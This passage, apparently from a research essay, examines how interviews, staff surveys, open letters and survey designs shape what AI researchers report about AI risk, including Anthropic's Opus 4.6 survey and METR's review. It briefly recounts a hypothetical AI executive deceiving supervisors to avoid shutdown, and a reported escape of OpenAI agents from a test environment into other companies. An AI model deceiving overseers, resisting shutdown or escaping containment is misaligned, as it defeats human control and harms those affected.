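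*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, held by video call. Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about the world in 50 years. Gates then reminded interviewees how far AI had come in the ten years since 2012, and said that more money, more talent, better algorithms and better hardware might eventually lead to systems able to do every current job, although progress might also hit a limit. Gates asked whether such systems would ever exist, and when, only after making this argument.

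The next argument concerned alignment. Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, and explained why it is hard to turn human wishes into mathematical goals. The interviewees then gave their views on the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

In the last argument, the chief executive realises that being shut down would spoil its plans. It needs human approval, so it sends its supervisors a one-page memo that leaves out inconvenient information. Gates asked whether intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and whether that was dangerous.

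Gates chose some questions based on how the conversation had gone. To avoid frustrating people, Gates was less likely to ask about working on alignment if they had rejected the arguments or did not expect advanced AI. As a result, 78% of those who rejected the shutdown argument have no recorded answer about such work, compared with 25% of those who accepted it. Thirteen of the 55 people with an answer were potentially interested, but that share is not a fair estimate of interest among all 97.

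### Opinions formed in conversation

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. The analysts counted anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it. If they had counted only people who never called it invalid, the share would have been at most 39%.

The same thing happened with predictions about advanced AI. The published figure of 75% who thought it would arrive eventually includes nine people who also said it never would. Without them the figure is 66%. The analysts checked four of the nine transcripts and found the denial came first in all four, which suggests that these people changed their minds as they talked.

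Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. Some may have known the idea by another name, but for the rest the interview recorded a reaction to something they had just learned. Their answers help show whether the argument would persuade researchers who heard it, but they are poor evidence that the interviewees were worried before Gates interviewed them.

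An interview that presents arguments can change the opinions it is meant to measure. Suppose that 35% of researchers would have agreed that advanced AI might be dangerous before hearing an argument, and 58% agree afterwards. Some of the 23-point increase may come from researchers whom the argument convinced, and some from researchers who did not want to contradict a pleasant interviewer. If the interviewer asks only afterwards, the 35% is never recorded, and the whole 58% looks like existing concern.

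Asking interviewees the same question before and after the argument would reveal any change in their answers, though they may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. A cleaner method is to ask a random half of them before the argument and the other half after it. With 97 interviews, this would reliably detect only a shift of nearly 30 points or more. Even a clear shift could reflect politeness rather than persuasion, and telling the two apart would require someone else to ask again later.

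### Two conversations in detail

It can be hard to decide which of an interviewee's answers to count. In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist first said that general AI was "very unlikely" to come from current methods and would take many huge improvements. About twelve minutes later, the interviewer, Gates, replied that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind had got surprising results simply by making their systems bigger, and might keep doing so without understanding them. The neuroscientist then said, "I think it's possible," and praised the companies' achievements.

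Moments later the neuroscientist was sceptical again, and said that a dislike of that kind of work might be biasing the answer. "Very unlikely" and "possible" don't contradict each other, so the neuroscientist may only have changed the emphasis. But a researcher who quoted just one of these passages could make the neuroscientist seem either dismissive or open-minded. Because the change came straight after the interviewer disagreed, it is hard to tell whether it reflects evidence about the companies or courtesy towards Gates.

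David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher who allowed his name to be published, took Gates's reaction as a sign of what others in the field thought. He had predicted that we will probably be horrified by the future and that this is the best we can hope for. *Interview with David Duvenaud* records that when Gates repeated a few of his words back to him, without expressing disagreement, he said that there were degrees of horror and added, "I guess your reaction makes me feel like I'm some sort of outlier here."

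A neutral question can also improve an answer. Duvenaud estimated that he had spent about 1,000 hours on "AGI research". Gates asked whether this meant building such systems or making them safe. Duvenaud said he had meant safety. On reflection, he said 1,000 sounded too high and reduced it to 400 or 500, whereas an online form would have recorded the first number in the wrong category.

### Changed minds and lasting effects

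Gates sometimes asked interviewees whether they had changed their minds during the conversation. Of the 58 whose answers were recorded, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Gates introduced the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share would be 24 of all 97 interviewees, or 25%.

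Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got answers from 82. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. The high response rate largely rules out that only enthusiasts replied. But Gates had also interviewed and paid them, so some may have said yes to be kind.

People who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more afraid of AI. Among all interviewees, 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. The analysts suggest that even unconvinced researchers found the discussion intellectually interesting. Some may have learned about a research field, and others may have become surer that its arguments were wrong. There was no comparison group of people who weren't interviewed, so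 it is unknown how many would have changed their views anyway after five months of AI news.

The follow-up supports the idea that people's reports of changing their minds were informative. Those who said yes during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and nobody who had said no reported doing anything new at work. Expressions of interest in alignment research were less informative. None of the 13 people who had expressed interest reported a new action, while a quarter of those who had declined did. The numbers are small, but some of that interest may have been politeness towards an interviewer who obviously cared about the subject.

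The project was meant to influence researchers as well as study them. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* recommends the conversations to readers who want to do outreach, and Gates sent interviewees further reading afterwards. The team also hoped that people would forward the *AI Risk Discussions website* to technical researchers. Changing a researcher's mind is a success for outreach, but it is a source of error when measuring existing opinion. The team did publish 83 of the transcripts, which lets others check its conclusions.

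### The roles that experts assign to interviewers

The sociologists Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz argue that experts judge an interviewer's knowledge, position and likely values from whatever cues they have, and choose what to say accordingly. The table lists the main roles that experts assign to interviewers in their account, with what experts tend to say and leave out in response to each.

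| How the expert sees the interviewer | What the expert tends to offer | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow expert | Technical detail and questions in return | Assumptions that both take for granted |
| Layperson | Patient explanations, often long ones | Complications and professional disputes |
| Authority who can judge the expert's work | Justifications and a good impression | Doubts and failures |
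| Accomplice on the same side | Confidences and frank criticism of others | Reasons for the values they share |
| Critic | Short, careful answers and self-defence | Details that an opponent could use |

Each of these roles affects the answers, and the best one depends on what the researcher wants to know. A layperson can ask why anyone would expect AI to resist being shut down, which might sound silly coming from a specialist. A critic gets less detail but may force an expert to give reasons that an accomplice wouldn't think to ask for. The account doesn't predict how many percentage points a role will shift an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction.

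Gates could plausibly fill several of these roles. Stanford's page *Vael Gates* lists a doctorate in neuroscience from Berkeley and research on computational models of social collaboration, so a machine-learning researcher might see an academic from a neighbouring field. The invitation did not mention that Gates was also part of the AI safety community.

The neuroscientist was openly unsure of Gates's role as interviewer, which shifted from layperson to something closer to a critic within about ten minutes. When Gates admitted to not knowing about hardware that imitates neurons, the neuroscientist patiently explained it as if to a layperson. Before explaining how small changes to an image can fool a neural network, the neuroscientist said, "I don't know what audience I'm supposed to be talking to in this interview." Gates answered, "just talk to me." Gates later acted more like a critic,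 defending the idea that bigger systems would keep improving, and the neuroscientist gave ground before returning to the original doubts.

Duvenaud, who called himself a hanger-on of the AI safety world, spoke more as if he were confiding in someone on his side. He admitted that status was probably his main motive, called his own field of statistics poor compared with computer science, and complained about his colleagues' views on bias in algorithms. He also assumed Gates knew what the safety community believed, and remarked that Gates presumably couldn't give him much feedback during the interview. Gates confirmed being part of that community only in the last minute, and told him that his views weren't very different from the community's. Hearing this at the start might have reassured him that he wasn't an outlier, but it would also have told him which opinions were normal in the community.

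Gates thinks the relationship between interviewer and interviewee matters a great deal. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compares it to therapy, where the bond between two people affects openness separately from the quality of the arguments. Gates believed that a friendly manner, some knowledge of AI and a post at a well-known university had all helped. These qualities are good reason to expect longer and franker answers, but they could also make people more reluctant to disappoint the interviewer. Since Gates conducted all the interviews, the data can't be used to estimate how much the answers would have changed with a different interviewer.

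Bensinger's respondents may have assigned him different roles too. He was a fellow expert or an accomplice to his colleagues at MIRI, but he may have been a critic to some people at OpenAI, which was building the systems he feared. This could have widened the gap between the 80% that MIRI's staff gave and the 21% that OpenAI's staff gave. It probably did not produce most of the gap, because people who expect disaster have more reason to join MIRI.

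### Interviews among colleagues

Interviewers don't need to explain the basic arguments to people who work in AI safety. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 safety specialists for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) about what human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe and what mistakes their field had made. McLean chose them for their seniority, the variety of their opinions and how easy they were to reach. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

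The participants seem to have treated McLean as a fellow expert. They often told him that his definition of human-level AI was bad and answered the question they preferred. They also criticised their own field for being insular, relying too much on theory, and helping the leading AI companies in ways that encouraged a race. An outside critic might have heard them defend it instead. But colleagues can leave a shared premise unexamined, and these interviews contain little on why the participants believed in existential risk.

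McLean asked participants to answer from their own model of the world without deferring to others, often called giving an "inside view". Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 40% by their own reasoning but say 20% after considering that many clever people disagree, and both figures would be sincere. A commenter on Bensinger's survey had suggested asking for both, and predicted that the adjusted figures would vary less between respondents. McLean's instruction should reduce deference to absent colleagues, though it can't stop people from reacting to the interviewer.

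It also can't remove the public audience. McLean published many of the participants' remarks under their names, so they could expect employers and friends to read them. People who already work on AI risk can probably admit to concern safely, but they may find it harder to criticise a colleague or an influential organisation. Many participants nevertheless criticised MIRI. McLean had approached some of its staff, but none was available, so the interviews include nobody from the group that may have inflated Bensinger's average.

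McLean acknowledges that the questions changed gradually in response to feedback and that participants understood them differently. One chart shows how many major breakthroughs participants expected before human-level AI, but McLean asked only some of them and guessed the others' answers from the "vibe of the conversation". An interviewer's expectations can affect such a guess even if they didn't affect what anyone said.

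Seven of the 17 participants accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every interview. The count therefore shows only that at least seven held the view and thought it worth discussing. Many participants also commented on early drafts, which would have helped McLean correct misunderstandings but gave participants a second chance to soften what they had said.

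## What laboratory staff say to employers, outside researchers and the public

Laboratory staff answer questions about AI from their employers, outside researchers and the press, and may find it convenient to give each audience a different answer. The published answers can't be compared directly because they come from different people answering different questions, but they show how an audience can affect a result. In the clearest case, five of 16 Anthropic employees gave their employer an inconvenient answer about a new model. Anthropic contacted all five again, then reported that none of the 16 held that view.

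### Answers with names attached

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers about how they used its Claude models at work (Anthropic, 2025). It received 132 responses, 68 through posts on internal message channels and 64 from the 207 people the research team messaged directly (a 31% response rate). The team also interviewed the first 53 people who responded.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins with the respondent's name, followed by questions about experience, direct reports and team. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. They reported the earlier year's usage by choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, the 28% could be off by up to 10 points even if everyone remembered perfectly.

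Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers weren't anonymous, and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. It recommends collecting data anonymously in future. Staff still complained, even though they could be identified. Several feared losing their skills, and one described coming to work every day to "put myself out of a job". Another worried less about losing skills personally than about being unable to supervise Claude properly. Employees can probably make these criticisms more safely than they can say that their company may cause a catastrophe.

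Anthropic also had computer records, which are not affected by employees' wish to please their managers. It analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that the longest run of actions Claude took without human input had grown from about 10 to 21 in six months. This supports the reports of heavier use, but not the reported 50% productivity gain. Anthropic also cites a 67% rise in the code changes each engineer completed per day after its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. That is closer to a measure of output, but engineers can complete more changes by making each one smaller.

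### Five answers that changed

Anthropic used another staff survey to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, needed extra precautions. Its safety policy at the time required them for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, because such a model could speed up the development of its successors. Automated tests were supposed to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached their limits. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on the survey, which covered 16 technical staff.

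Anthropic describes the survey in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's tests. Respondents judged whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

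Anthropic contacted the last five directly. It says several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the system card, it says none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job, now or with near-term improvements.

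METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). According to the review, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected in its original review that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who hadn't answered.

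It is reasonable to contact people who may have misread a question, and contacting only those who gave one of the answers can still make the result more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees believe a model could replace a researcher, and that one in ten of all employees misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Eighteen of the believers and eight of the others would then say yes, for a total of 26. If the company talks to those 26 and corrects the eight mistakes, the total falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. It is still two short because nobody contacts the two believers who said no by mistake.

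But the follow-up does harm if it also makes people back away from honest answers. If a quarter of the 18 did so, the total would fall to 13 or 14. METR suggested that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. A company could reduce the problem by having outsiders contact a random selection of people on both sides of the question.

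### How the survey framed its question

The lowest answer the 16 employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at zero would both have chosen it. So even a unanimous result could hide a risk that most people would consider far too high to ignore. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

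METR also thought the wording might encourage low estimates. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the stricter safety level applied. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Such wording could produce a demand effect without anyone putting pressure on employees.

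The sample was also too small to rule out substantial disagreement within the company. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and all of them had said no without any follow-up, up to about 17% of the technical staff could still have believed the opposite, at the 95% confidence level.

The survey on Opus 4.6 and the study of Claude at work probably created opposite pressures. An employee who wanted to please her employer would exaggerate how much Claude helped her when answering the work study, but would understate what Claude could do when answering the survey, since a "no" made the release simpler. Loyalty could therefore lead employees to make their company's models sound either more or less capable.

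METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and months of public use without reports of such automation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was justified but responded "Yikes" to the reliance on a staff survey. METR was also limited in what it could say, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of its review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it wants to end such general veto rights.

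### The next model, without the follow-up

In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey of 18 people about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", but it did not hold one this time.

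The staff's first answers were almost the same for both models, at five of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. The published results appear to show a shift from none of 16 to five of 18 because of the follow-up. It is odd that the share of first answers didn't rise, given that Anthropic described the new model's capability gains as above the previous trend. But with such small samples, a real increase of 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

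Anthropic concluded that the survey results were "consistent with" the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. In a passage discussed on the forum LessWrong, Zvi objected that they were also consistent with the opposite. He is right that consistency alone proves little. If about a quarter of the staff expect so little of an entry-level researcher that they would say yes whatever the model could do, five yeses out of 18 are no evidence either way. In making its decision, Anthropic gave more weight to its extensive use of the model and to the judgement of the official responsible for its safety policy than to the survey.

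Who takes part in a survey can affect its results as much as how they answer. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, while the Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic called these estimates more modest than those in its earlier surveys, even though the model was newer. A reader who compared only the averages might think that Claude had become less useful.

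Outsiders can learn what happens inside these companies from sources other than staff surveys. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. This helps outsiders check the companies' claims about their models, but it does not measure what employees believe.

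### Honest mistakes about speed

Employees can be wrong about their own work even when they aren't hiding anything. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

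Loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because the programmers weren't assessing their own employer's product. They seem to have sincerely misjudged their speed. Anonymity would remove any pressure on Anthropic's staff to praise Claude, but their estimates would still be too high if they made the same kind of mistake.

Anthropic replies that AI slowed the programmers down in conditions, such as large and familiar codebases, that resemble the tasks its own staff choose not to give to Claude. Its employees may therefore have learned to use AI where it helps. This is plausible, but the employees' own estimates can't establish it, because those estimates are in doubt.

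The trial's result also may not hold for newer models. METR started a follow-up later in 2025, and the early results suggested that AI was now saving time. But METR considered them unreliable because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the follow-up understated the gain. This is nonresponse bias in which tasks are missing as well as people.

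People can also disagree about what counts as a gain. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because speed and value can differ. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She finishes ten times faster, but if she would never have spent more than two hours on the chart, a tenfold gain overstates the value. Anthropic's staff estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude, so the difference between speed and value could substantially affect their answers.

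Productivity is one of the few subjects on which researchers can tell guarded answers from mistaken ones, because they can compare the answers with measurements, which do not exist for extinction risk. If measurements show a productivity gain of 20%, engineers who report 50% to their manager and 20% in a survey that hides individual answers are probably flattering the product to their manager. Those who report 50% both times are probably mistaken.

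METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt that staff can accurately judge AI's effects on their work. It is especially sceptical of estimates of how much new scaffolding could improve a model that people have hardly used. This doubt applies equally to the employees who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher and those who thought it couldn't.

### What staff tell outside researchers

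*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about what happens when AI systems do AI research themselves. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them (14%) in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Two earlier interview studies on similar questions had only eight and five participants.

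The interviewer told participants that they could skip any question and were speaking for themselves, not necessarily for their organisation. The team replaced names with pseudonyms, promised to delete the recordings, and let people review their quotes before publication. These are strong protections, though people who review their quotes can also soften them. The paper doesn't report how often anyone skipped a question or changed a quote. It generally describes participants only by role and type of employer, but an appendix names one student's university. That student is probably still hard to identify, but a cautious employee of a small team might notice the slip when deciding whether to agree to a similar interview.

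Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This isn't an estimate of how common the view is, because the team recruited some people through their publications on the subject and ten through personal networks and recommendations. The team also asked about risk after a long discussion of accelerating AI progress and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. That discussion would have made the subject seem important even to someone who rarely thought about it.

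The counts also depend on how the researchers treated qualified answers. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for their own use. In the results, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal. Six others gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company, and the 17 may include most of them. The team used Claude to classify the answers for its charts and did not measure how well different coders would agree.

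### Company staff and academics

All the participants at leading companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One had been impressed that leaders raised their worries openly and encouraged staff to think about them. This suggests that some staff can talk about danger at work, at least on this topic, but they may still feel unsafe raising the same worries with a journalist.

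Academics described a different risk, that of losing credibility. A doctoral student said that people who raise the subject might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher recalled that people at universities feared losing funding if they talked about it. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Most of those who were only slightly concerned about automated research were academics.

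Guarded answers could hide opposite beliefs at universities and companies. A worried university researcher has a reason to sound sceptical, while a company employee who doubts that AI will improve itself has a reason to sound convinced if the company's leaders expect it to. If people in both groups guard their answers in these ways, the published gap between companies and universities is larger than the real one.

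The gap could also come entirely from sincere differences in belief. Participants pointed out that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that company staff see new systems first. One said that seeing earlier predictions of failure proved wrong had strongly impressed people at the laboratories. More sceptical participants replied that companies answer to investors instead of reviewers and have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

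Former employees might help separate these explanations, because they have seen the systems but no longer answer to the company. Most current staff saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the four former employees had mixed views. The difference is consistent with current staff being guarded, but doubters may also be more likely to leave, and four people are far too few to show which explanation is right.

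### What candour can cost

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement. Vox reported that month that the agreement banned them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the ban existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the provision should not have existed. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where the two sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Silence from people who left before then is hard to interpret, because they may have had no concerns or may have kept quiet because of a contract.

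In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to create anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

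A Californian law on the most advanced AI systems, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law is designed for reports of danger, so an engineer who tells a survey or newspaper that she puts the risk of extinction at 20% can't count on its protection.

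No law can protect an engineer from every consequence of speaking out about AI risk. Her shares may lose value if her warning scares off investors. She must keep trade secrets confidential, and may leave out the evidence behind her opinion because it concerns an unreleased model. Colleagues may find her difficult, and a future employer may search for her name and find the warning. These pressures are much stronger for a public statement than for an answer in a well-protected survey, and they could lead people to withhold details even when they are willing to share a general view.

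### More than a thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building the most capable models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

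Signing carried less risk than it had in 2024 because senior people had signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also said, in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace. Employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, and a few may have signed because their bosses had.

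Staff who signed another letter were in a more awkward position. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The table compares the three letters.

| Letter | Signatories | Main request | Employers' position |
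|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | 13 | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | The letter criticised their practices |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | Nearly 1,000 | Limits on military use of AI | Reportedly negotiating with the military |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 on the first day | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | Senior executives signed |

The military letter suggests that many laboratory employees are willing to publicly oppose what their company seems about to do, at least when hundreds of colleagues join them. But opposing a military contract may be easier than saying that the company's main product could kill everyone.

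An open letter can't show what share of staff agree with it, because signatories select themselves. If 20,000 people had been eligible to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, its 1,324 signatories would be 6.6% of them. The rest would include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter, and people who agreed but dislike petitions. Asking a random sample of 500 employees whether they supported the same text would give much better evidence of how common support was.

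A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is, so the number of signatures can't be converted into a median like ESPAI's. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might reasonably sign because preparing to slow down seems like an easy precaution, while someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably refuse because she doesn't trust the government to manage AI.

The letter's timing probably mattered too. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter might have attracted fewer signatories before that news. If so, some signatories may have learned something new about the danger, while others may have long been worried but found it easier to say so once it was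 in the news.

### People who leave

Public warnings from former employees come from an even more selective group. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are very worried about catastrophe. In one year, 10% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, so 20 worried people and 40 others become former employees. If half of the worried group and one in 20 of the others publish their reasons for leaving, the public hears from ten worried people and two others. Five in six public statements express grave concern, although only one in five employees was very worried.

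These warnings can still be true, and people who have left may be able to say things that current staff cannot. For example, it would be risky for a current employee to claim, as Jacob Coxon has, that executives express more fear in private than in the press. But people who have given up a well-paid job also have a reason to describe the danger in a way that justifies leaving, and may do so without realising it. Those who join a campaign or found a safety organisation may also need to keep the subject in the news.

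The most useful statements by former staff are those that others can check. The claim that OpenAI's exit terms threatened departing employees' shares could be tested against the agreement, and the company changed its terms after the claim was reported. A claim that most colleagues are secretly terrified is much harder to test, because doing so requires knowing what people outside the speaker's circle believe. Friends usually share opinions, so a worried employee may sincerely overestimate how many colleagues agree with her.

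### When alarm is useful to a company

Companies can also benefit when their staff sound worried. A warning that a new model could transform the world implies that the model is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI laboratories needed to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depended on managing investors' expectations and showing growth. He was explaining why companies would release their models, but the same need for money gives them a reason to make the models sound extraordinary.

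Warnings can also support rules that would hurt competitors. Willison reports that Amodei warned about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks while discussing open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of someone else's. Anthropic sells access to its own models, so such restrictions could help its business. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and the dangers may be real even if it would profit from measures against them.

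Some admissions are harder to explain as marketing because they harm the speaker's company. Axios reports that Altman said the escape of OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause model training. The incident may have advertised what the agents could do, but it also revealed that OpenAI had failed to contain them, which would not reassure customers. A vague warning about powerful future AI does the company much less harm, so it is weaker evidence that the speaker is worried.

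## Survey designs that detect guarded answers

A survey can estimate how many people in a group have done something without recording which of them did it. Suppose an outside team wants to know how many employees of an AI company have withheld a safety concern from their manager. If the team asks directly, those who have done so have an obvious reason not to admit it. Two designs, the list experiment and the crosswise method, let employees answer truthfully without revealing whether they have withheld a concern. Both need more respondents than a direct question does, and both can wrongly count people who have withheld nothing.

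### Counting true statements

In a list experiment, the team randomly splits the staff into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I have a sister", "I have been to Iceland", "I read a novel last month" and "I play an instrument". The other half sees the same four plus the statement about withholding a safety concern. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them but not which ones, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal whether an engineer has withheld a concern.

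Because chance decided who saw which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to the average count in each half. The rest of the difference comes from the fifth statement:

share who withheld a concern = average count with five statements − average count with four

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.9, the estimate is 0.2, or 20% of the staff.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey that followed Kenya's 2007 election. One group saw four statements about the campaign and reported that 1.73 were true on average. A second group also saw a statement that they had received money from a party or politician, and its average was 1.93, which implies that about 20% had received money. For a third group, the extra statement was that money had decided their vote, and the group's average implies that this was true of 23%. The second share can't actually be larger than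 the first, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance easily explains the difference. When asked directly, a similar share admitted receiving money, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced them. Laboratory staff might likewise admit to having a concern but not to hiding it.

The estimate is correct only if people count the sensitive statement honestly and its presence doesn't change how they count the others. An engineer alarmed by the sensitive statement might report a lower total to distance herself from the whole list. The method also doesn't protect someone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Researchers therefore include some statements that are rarely true, and try to choose ones that are seldom true of the same person.

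In a survey of a company's employees, the harmless statements should also be about private life. If they were about work, such as changing teams or speaking at a conference, a manager who knew which ones were true of an engineer could subtract them from the engineer's total and work out the answer to the fifth, sensitive statement.

### How many people a list experiment needs

The harmless statements protect people by adding noise, and the noise makes the estimate imprecise. Suppose that 738 people take part, as many as answered the 2022 ESPAI, with 369 in each half, and that the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error is then

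1.96 × √(1/369 + 1/369) = 0.144

or about 14 points. If 30% of the same 738 people answered "yes" to a direct question, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 738), or about 3 points. The list experiment would need roughly 14,000 people to be as precise. With the 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, its margin would be nearly 100 points.

A precise estimate can still be wrong, so the better method depends on how much people hide. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 points. With the same sample size, the bias would have to exceed 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two methods. In the 196 comparisons where researchers had expected people to under-report, the bias averaged only 4 points.

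Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists of different harmless statements and adding the sensitive statement to one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance, so the margin in the example falls from 14 points to 10. They can also first ask everyone directly whether they agree with the sensitive statement, then use the list only to look for people who agree but didn't admit it. In published applications this reduced the variance by 12% to 50%, but asking directly first may make guarded people warier.

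### Saying whether two answers match

In the crosswise method, each person considers two questions, one sensitive ("Have you withheld a safety concern from your manager?") and one harmless ("Was your mother born in January, February or March?"). The person reports only whether the two answers are the same. Let π be the share who have withheld a concern and p the share whose mothers were born in those months, which is about 0.25. Assume the two facts are unrelated. There are four possible cases.

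| Withheld a concern | Mother born January to March | Report | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same | πp |
| Yes | No | Different | π(1 − p) |
| No | Yes | Different | (1 − π)p |
| No | No | Same | (1 − π)(1 − p) |

The share who report "same", written λ, is the sum of the first and last rows:

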